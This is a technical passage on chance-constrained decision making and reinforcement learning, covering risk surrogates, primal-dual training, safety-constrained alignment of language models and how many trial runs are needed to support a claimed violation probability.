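$$D^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2\,w_t\,c_t\big).$$

They compared five learning methods on simulated tasks, each with a 2% limit on the probability of overspending, and trained each method 30 times. The method with no constraint and one of the two that limit CVaR overspent in more than 4% of runs on every task. The table shows the other three, which constrain the probability of overspending, the CVaR and the Cantelli condition, respectively. Each cell shows the probability of exceeding the budget and the average reward, both averaged over the second half of training.

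| Task | Probability limit | CVaR limit | Cantelli condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a battery budget | 3.0%, reward 203 | 3.8%, reward 123 | 0.2%, reward 81 |
| Reaching a target among hazards | 6.0%, reward 12.1 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 | 1.1%, reward 4.0 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 4.1%, reward 0.96 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 | 1.6%, reward 0.67 |

Meeting the CVaR limit guarantees the 2% limit, but the learned walking robot exceeded its budget in 3.8% of runs. Such a guarantee applies only if the learner meets the surrogate, and these learners worked with noisy estimates. The Cantelli method also missed its own condition in the first two tasks, but the condition was strict enough that the original limit still held. This strictness lowered the reward considerably.

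The condition holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. If the total cost were normally distributed, a mean about 2 standard deviations below the cost limit would be enough to keep the probability of exceeding it to 2%, whereas Cantelli's inequality requires 7. Assuming a normal distribution would have been a serious mistake in these tests. The trained walking robots typically had a mean 6.1 standard deviations below the limit, so under a normal distribution they would have exceeded it about once in a billion runs. The actual rate was about two million times higher.

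### Boole's inequality

Boole's inequality is the usual surrogate for a limit on the probability of any accident. It is the earlier bound that adds up the risks at the separate steps:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any accident})\le\sum_t\mathbb{P}(\text{accident at step }t).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the occupancy measure of the original model, so the program needs no flag. In the example, the constraint is $0.1\,x_1(\text{fast})+0.2\,x_2(\text{fast})\le0.15$. The best policy goes fast only at step 2, with probability 0.75, and earns 8.25. The best policy under the exact limit earns 8.85. The difference arises because the new constraint counts a second accident as much as the first. An owner who cares about every accident may prefer this constraint.

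The inequality also leaves open how to split the allowance among the steps. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) gives each condition its own limit and requires the limits to add up to no more than the total allowance. For general optimisation problems, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) states that optimising the split as well makes the problem intractable. A finite MDP avoids this difficulty because the probability of an accident at each step is linear in the occupancy measure. The linear program needs only one constraint on the sum of these probabilities, and solving it also finds the best split.

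If accidents at different steps are independent and the limit is small, Boole's inequality overestimates the risk only slightly. Fifty steps with a risk of 0.1% each add up to 5%, and the true probability is 4.88%. The overestimate is much larger when unsafe steps come in clusters. Suppose a robot takes two seconds to cross a flooded strip. Each crossing counts as two unsafe steps if a step lasts one second, and as twenty if it lasts a tenth of a second. With the shorter steps, a 5% limit on the summed risk allows a crossing in only 0.25% of runs. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) describes the same effect in drone and driving problems, where a method based on Boole's inequality ignores the correlation between steps and becomes more conservative as their number grows.

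A designer can avoid much of this by counting entries into the unsafe set instead of steps spent there. Whether a move enters the set depends only on the current state and the next one, so this count needs no flag either. Each entry counts once, however short the steps are, but repeated entries in the same run still add up.

Learning methods often use Boole's inequality as well. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (2020) notes that such methods can produce policies that are much safer than required and therefore earn less reward. Mestres and colleagues point out that discounting costs can also weaken the guarantee. They assign a cost of $1-\delta/N$ to an unsafe state and $-\delta/N$ to a safe one, where $N$ is the number of states in a run, and require the average total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe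 states to $\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 states, setting $\delta$ to 5% guarantees only a limit of about 6.5%, because later unsafe states count for less. Replacing $\delta/N$ with a smaller constant restores the 5% limit.

Boole's inequality can also replace the total-cost limit without a running total. The designer splits the budget into step budgets $b_t$ that add up to $C$. If the total exceeds $C$, at least one step must have exceeded its own budget, so

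$$\mathbb{P}(D>C)\le\sum_t\mathbb{P}\big(c_t(s_t,a_t)>b_t\big).$$

In the example, the owner can give step 1 a budget of 0 and step 2 a budget of 1. The constraint is then $x_1(\text{fast})\le0.1$, and the agent earns the full 11.5. It earns 6.1 with the opposite split and only 1.1 with an equal split. A good split exists here because the agent's choices fully determine its costs. When costs are random, a step can't use budget left over from an earlier step.

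### Choosing a surrogate

A surrogate's strictness depends heavily on the shape of the cost distribution. The table shows the smallest whole-number budget at which each of two policies satisfies each constraint when $\alpha=0.1$. Under the first policy, each of 50 steps costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the second, a single breakdown costs 1,000 in 5% of runs, and there are no other costs.

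| Constraint | Needs a running total | 50 small random costs | One rare breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending probability at most 0.1 | Yes | 30 | 0 |
| Step budgets with Boole's inequality | No | 50 | 0 |
| Average overshoot at most 0.1 | Yes | 31 | 998 |
| CVaR at most the budget | Yes | 32 | 500 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | Yes | 36 | 704 |
| Average cost at most a tenth of the budget | No | 250 | 500 |

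When many small costs add up, CVaR is only slightly stricter than the original limit. Markov's cap is useless in this case, since it rejects a budget of 200 for a policy whose total cost can never exceed 50. The constraints differ more when costs are rare and large. The breakdown policy satisfies the original limit with any budget, because its 5% chance of a large loss is below the permitted 10%, but it satisfies the constraints that account for the size of the loss only if the budget is large. Whether this strictness is a defect depends on whether the designer can accept a loss of 1,000 in one run out of twenty.

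Model size matters mainly when choosing between the rows that need a running total and those that don't. Step budgets and caps on the average use the original states, so counting in cents instead of euros doesn't make their programs larger. CVaR needs about as many pairs as the exact method, plus a search over $\eta$, so a designer who can solve the exact program, perhaps after rounding the costs, has no computational reason to use CVaR in a linear program. For a reach-avoid limit, the flag at most doubles the number of states, so Boole's inequality is rarely worth using in a finite model.

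A compromise between Markov's cap and the full counter is to fix $\eta$ below $C$ and require $\mathbb{E}[(D-\eta)^+]\le\alpha(C-\eta)$. This guarantees the limit, and the counter only has to run up to $\eta$, because every cost after that adds in full to the excess over $\eta$. Suppose $C=200$, $\alpha=0.1$, and a policy spends 50 in 95% of runs and 250 in the rest. Its average of 60 is far above Markov's cap of 20. With $\eta=100$, its average excess is 7.5, below the permitted 10, and the counter needs 101 values instead of 202.

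A surrogate can also generate candidate policies. The designer can solve the small program for several caps on average spending, including caps that give no guarantee, and keep the best policy whose true overspending probability is acceptable. Calculating that probability for a fixed policy takes one forward pass over the pairs, which is much less computation than solving a linear program on them. In the example, a cap of 0.2 gives a policy that never overspends, so the owner can loosen the cap. At 1.1, the program returns the policy that goes fast with probability 0.1 at step 1 and always at step 2. This policy overspends with probability exactly 0.1 and earns 11.5. In larger models, this search may miss the best policy because it considers only policies that ignore past spending.

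## Learning a policy from trial runs and checking that it meets the limit

The linear programs in the earlier sections require the transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't know them can estimate them from trial runs and then solve the estimated model. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent improves its policy directly from the results of its runs.

### The primal-dual loop

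Reinforcement learning can handle either limit by putting a price on violations, like the price of risk in the earlier sections. Let $Y$ be 1 if a run violates the limit and 0 otherwise, $R$ the total reward of the run, and $\delta$ the accepted probability of a violation. The learner repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record $R$ and $Y$.
2. Adjust the policy to raise the average of $R-\lambda Y$.
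3. Adjust the multiplier: $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(Y-\delta)\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is safer than the limit requires. Researchers call this loop primal-dual because it alternates between updating the policy, the unknown in the original (primal) problem, and updating $\lambda$, the unknown in the dual problem.

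Take the two-step example in which the run continues after an accident and the owner accepts an accident probability of 0.15. Suppose that in every round the learner finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ and knows its exact accident probability. Let $\lambda$ start at 0 and let $\eta=10$. At first the best policy always goes fast. Its accident probability is 0.28, so $\lambda$ rises by 1.3 per round and passes 55 after 43 rounds. The best policy then goes fast at step 1 and carefully at step 2, unless an accident has already happened. Its accident probability is 0.1, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.5 per round until it is below 55 again. The first policy is now best again, so the learner keeps switching between the two.

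The rises and falls balance if the learner always goes fast in about 28% of the rounds. This is the same weight as in the best lottery, so the average over all rounds is a reward of 8.85 with an accident probability of 0.15. No single round achieves this, because the policy in each round is either too risky or earns only 6.1.

In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain prove a guarantee of this kind for reach-avoid limits. If the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for each $\lambda$, the long-run average probability of staying safe is at least $1-\delta$, and the average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta(1-\delta)^2/2+\varepsilon$. In the example, the first term is 3.6 with $\eta=10$. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.1 reduces it to 0.036, but $\lambda$ then takes more than 4,200 rounds to reach 55. The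 proof doesn't cover the loop used in their experiments, which saves computation by adjusting the policy only once per round.

Chow and colleagues used multipliers in a similar way for limits on total cost. They proved that their method converges to locally optimal policies, which no small change can improve. The policy that earns 6.1 in the owner's budget problem is an example.

### What the learner must observe

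For a reach-avoid limit, the learner needs the flag as an input, and it should apply the penalty $\lambda$ only at the first entry into the unsafe set. Without the flag, the best Markov policy in the example goes fast with probability 0.33 at step 1 and 0.60 at step 2, and earns about 8.30 instead of 8.85.

For a total-cost limit, the learner needs the running total. If costs are never negative, it can apply the penalty $\lambda$ when the total first passes the threshold. A neural network can take the running total as one extra input, so the policy doesn't need a table with a row for every pair of state and total. The learner still needs enough runs with different totals to learn how to act at each one.

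Jiang and colleagues add the running total cost to the inputs of two standard learning methods. In one of them, they start with a chosen penalty rate and multiply it by 0.95 whenever the last few runs all stayed within the budget. Otherwise they leave it unchanged. A single run over budget stops the rate from falling, so this rule is stricter than a limit on the share of runs that go over budget.

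They also prove that if every run over the budget gets the same penalty, the resulting policy is optimal for some accepted probability $\alpha$. But the designer can't always get the desired $\alpha$ this way. In the example, the choices tie at a penalty of 5, and every other penalty gives an $\alpha$ of 0 or 1.

### Why rare violations slow learning down

Each run gives a signal of 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise. With $\delta=0.01$, one violation raises $\lambda$ as much as 99 safe runs lower it. If the policy's true probability of a violation is exactly 1%, a batch of 100 runs contains no violations 37% of the time, so the policy appears perfectly safe, and two or more 26% of the time, so it appears at least twice as risky as allowed. Estimating the probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 runs if the probability is 1% and 100,000 if it is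 0.1%.

Adjusting the policy is harder still, because the learner must know how the probability responds to small changes in the policy. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave the first formula for this. Let $\theta$ be the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let $G=1-Y$, which is 1 for a safe run. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}(G=1)=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

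The formula holds because the probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition probabilities drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$, so the learner doesn't need to know them. The learner makes all the actions in a run slightly more likely if the run was safe and changes nothing if it was unsafe.

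Early in training, when most runs are unsafe, the learner therefore gets few updates. Late in training, nearly every run is safe and the updates largely cancel out. The learner can use $G-1$ instead of $G$, which makes the actions of unsafe runs less likely and ignores safe runs. The average update stays the same, but if only 1% of runs are unsafe, the other 99% produce no update.

Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by estimating, for each step, the probability that the rest of the run will be safe, given the current state and action. This estimate becomes the action's weight, as long as the run has been safe so far. In the example, an agent that goes fast at step 2 without an earlier accident gets a weight of 0.8 in every run. With the original formula, the weight is 1 in 80% of these runs and 0 in the rest. The learner has to estimate the 0.8 from the same rare violations, but it can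 combine all the runs that passed through that state. The paper proves that the weights vary less, but gives only an intuitive argument that the complete update does too.

### One policy or a mixture

Shen and colleagues, who use the moving-window limit, prove under mild continuity assumptions that an optimal policy never needs more than two actions in any state. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The argument is the same as for lotteries over two policies, but applied to each action's long-run reward and its probability of staying safe over the next $T$ steps. If the accepted risk is zero, one action per state is enough.

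The training method uses a simpler coin with fixed odds. It draws several risk levels at random, trains a policy for each with an existing learning algorithm, and solves a small linear program for the best weights on these policies. At most two policies get a positive weight, as in the best lottery for the owner's budget problem.

The existing algorithms limit a discounted expected number of unsafe states, so the method trains on a surrogate. Shen and colleagues report that on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the method collected more reward than existing algorithms under the same safety limits.

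Cordiano and colleagues claim that a mixture is unnecessary. They prove that their loop, which also raises and lowers a multiplier, converges to a deterministic policy that is optimal and meets the limit, but the proof assumes that the accident probabilities of successive policies settle at one value. In the two-step example, these probabilities keep alternating between 0.28 and 0.1, and the best deterministic policy earns 6.1 instead of 8.85, so the result can't hold for models like this one. It is more plausible for continuous states, where a single deterministic policy can be optimal, as explained in the section on getting a policy.

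The test uses a simulated vehicle that moves towards a target for 30 steps under random disturbances. A rectangular obstacle is in the way, and the vehicle may hit it in at most 10% of runs. The method has a model of the vehicle, so it uses samples only to train a neural network that estimates future costs for every position and multiplier. The test compares the method with a controller that replans at every step using 25 randomly drawn disturbance sequences.

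| From one starting point, 200 runs each | Learned policy | Replanning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the obstacle | 4.5% | 17% |
| Average discounted cost | 528 | 672 |
| Computing time per step | 0.01 s | 2.94 s |

Cordiano and colleagues note that 25 sequences were too few for the controller to meet the limit, and that a cap on its computing time may have hurt its performance. The learned policy used less than half of its allowance at this starting point. This may be due to errors in the network, or to a gap between the probabilities of two routes that only a mixture of the two could fill.

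They also did 500 runs from each of 185 starting points. The share of runs that hit the obstacle was at most 10% for 168 of the points, between 10% and 20% for 11, and between 20% and 71% for the other six.

### Estimating the model first

Yi and colleagues take the other approach for limits on discounted total cost in a 2025 paper in *IEEE Control Systems Letters*. Their method samples every action in every state $N$ times to estimate the transition probabilities. It then simulates every deterministic policy $M$ times in the estimated model, discards those that exceed the budget too often, and returns the best remaining policy. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state.

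The estimated probability of staying within the budget has three sources of error: the estimated model, the finite number of simulated runs, and the cut-off after $T$ steps. The bound on the number of samples needed to guarantee a correct sorting of the policies grows with the square of the number of states and with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between any policy's probability of staying within the budget and the required probability. If $\Delta$ shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound grows a hundredfold. If some policy's probability exactly equals the required one, there is no bound.

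The number of policies is another obstacle. A model with 3 actions has 59,049 stationary deterministic policies if it has 10 states and about 3.5 billion if it has 20. The method also doesn't consider policies that randomise or use the running total.

### Language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The text already contains everything that a flag or a running total would record, so neither limit requires a larger state. It is hard to decide which answers count as harmful and to estimate small probabilities.

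Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. The Safe RLHF variant adds a second model that scores how harmful an answer is. Safe RLHF limits the average of these scores, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the original aim is for every possible answer to score below zero, but neural networks can't easily handle that requirement, so many papers limit the average instead, which still allows some very harmful answers.

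If a harmful answer scored 1 and any other answer 0, the average score would equal the probability of a harmful answer, and limiting that average would be a reach-avoid limit with one check at the end of the answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the average score from a classifier trained on answers labelled harmful or harmless, and these scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, a refusal that people labelled safe scores 0.35. A model that gave only such refusals would average 0.35, while one that gave answers scoring 1 a fifth of the time and 0.05 otherwise would average only 0.24.

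Pandit and colleagues also object that the primal-dual loop gives guarantees only on average over the training rounds, and that developers can't average the weights of large models from different rounds. They instead use a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average score exceeds its limit.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires that, for every threshold, the trained model's harm score exceed the threshold no more often than a reference model's does. This is a total-cost chance constraint at every threshold, with the reference model's probability of exceeding the threshold as the limit. If the reference model gives very harmful answers 5% of the time, the trained model may give them up to 5% of the time.

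*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a model under a deliberately strict cost limit and then tests it. The guarantee limits the probability that the whole procedure returns a model that breaks the cost limit, not the probability that a model gives a harmful answer.

Training a finished model further on new data can weaken its safe behaviour. To address this, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, collect prompts with safe answers and measure how much the further training raises the loss on each answer. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the answer, summed over the answer's tokens. At most 5% of the answers may have a loss increase above 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about 10% in the answer's probability.

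This has the form of a total-cost limit, but the answers are fixed, so the sum is easy to compute and there are no future actions to plan. It doesn't limit how often the model's own answers are harmful.

For training, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the share of answers above the threshold with a smooth surrogate. With their main settings, the surrogate limits the average loss increase to at most 0.005, counting decreases as zero. This is Markov's cap from the previous section, 5% of the threshold of 0.1. Their main experiments therefore still limit an average, although decreases on some answers can't offset increases on others.

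In these experiments, they trained three models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They report that their method consistently outperformed seven existing defences on three tasks. None of the methods described here sets a fixed limit on the probability that a model's own answers are harmful, so a developer who needs such a limit has to measure that probability.

### Checking a fixed policy

If the model is known and the policy $\pi$ is fixed, the probability $v(s)$ of entering the unsafe set $U$ from state $s$ solves a system of linear equations:

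$$v(s)=1\ \text{ for } s\in U,\qquad v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \text{ for } s\notin U .$$

Each state has one equation, and the state includes the step number if the task has a deadline. For runs that may never end, the probability is the smallest non-negative solution of these equations. For a total-cost limit, the designer needs the distribution of the total, which can be intractable to calculate exactly, as an earlier section showed.

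This difference disappears when the designer checks a policy with trial runs, because each run either violates the limit or doesn't. Suppose $n$ independent runs contain no violation. If the true probability of a violation were $p_0$ or higher, this would happen with probability at most $(1-p_0)^n$. Requiring that to be at most 0.05 gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} .$$

For $p_0=0.01$ the test needs 299 runs, and for $p_0=0.001$ it needs 2,995. "At most 1% with 95% confidence" means that a policy with a risk above 1% would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the policy is safe with probability 95%.

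If up to $k$ violations are acceptable, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_0^{\,i}(1-p_0)^{n-i}\le0.05 .$$

The table shows how many runs this takes.

| Violations in the test | To support "at most 10%" | To support "at most 1%" | To support "at most 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |

For the vehicle that hit the obstacle in 9 of 200 runs, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 7.7% on the risk, which is within the 10% limit. The results for the 185 starting points are weaker evidence. With 500 runs, the formula gives a bound of 10% or less only if there are at most 38 hits (7.6%), but Cordiano and colleagues counted a point as within the limit if it had up to 50 hits.

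An optimal policy usually fails such a test because its probability of a violation is the highest allowed. The owner's best policy overspends in exactly 10% of runs, so it passes the 29-run test less than 5% of the time. The owner can aim for 5% instead, which lowers the average reward from 11.5 to 11.25. A test of 200 runs that allows 12 violations also supports the claim that the probability of overspending is at most 10%, and the 5% policy passes it about 80% of the time.

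If the policy is a lottery, the tester has to draw from it again before every run. With the best lottery for the owner's budget problem, a tester who draws once and uses the result for all 29 runs sees no violations with probability 0.9 and 29 violations with probability 0.1.

### What the test doesn't cover

The calculation assumes that the test runs come from the same conditions as later use. Suppose a robot passes a 299-run test in dry weather, but 5% of its real runs are in the rain. Those runs were not tested and could all fail, so the overall risk could be almost 6%. A test that mixes starting points has a similar weakness, because the average risk can be low even when the risk from a few points is very high.

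The method used to detect violations can also make mistakes. The classifier of Pandit and colleagues agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. If a classifier misses half of all harmful answers, 299 answers without a flag support only the claim that the probability of a harmful answer is at most 2%. If it flags a few percent of harmless answers, even a model that never gives a harmful answer will probably fail the test.

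A policy with a 1% risk passes a 299-run test about once in 20 attempts, so repeating the test until the policy passes makes the result worthless. Extending a failed test also weakens the result, but less. If the tester continues to 473 runs whenever the first 299 contain one violation, a policy with a 1% risk has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Testing many candidates causes the same problem. If a developer trains 20 policies, each with a risk of 1%, and tests each one with 299 runs, there is a 64% probability that at least one passes. The developer can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With 20 tests, each policy then needs 597 runs without a violation.
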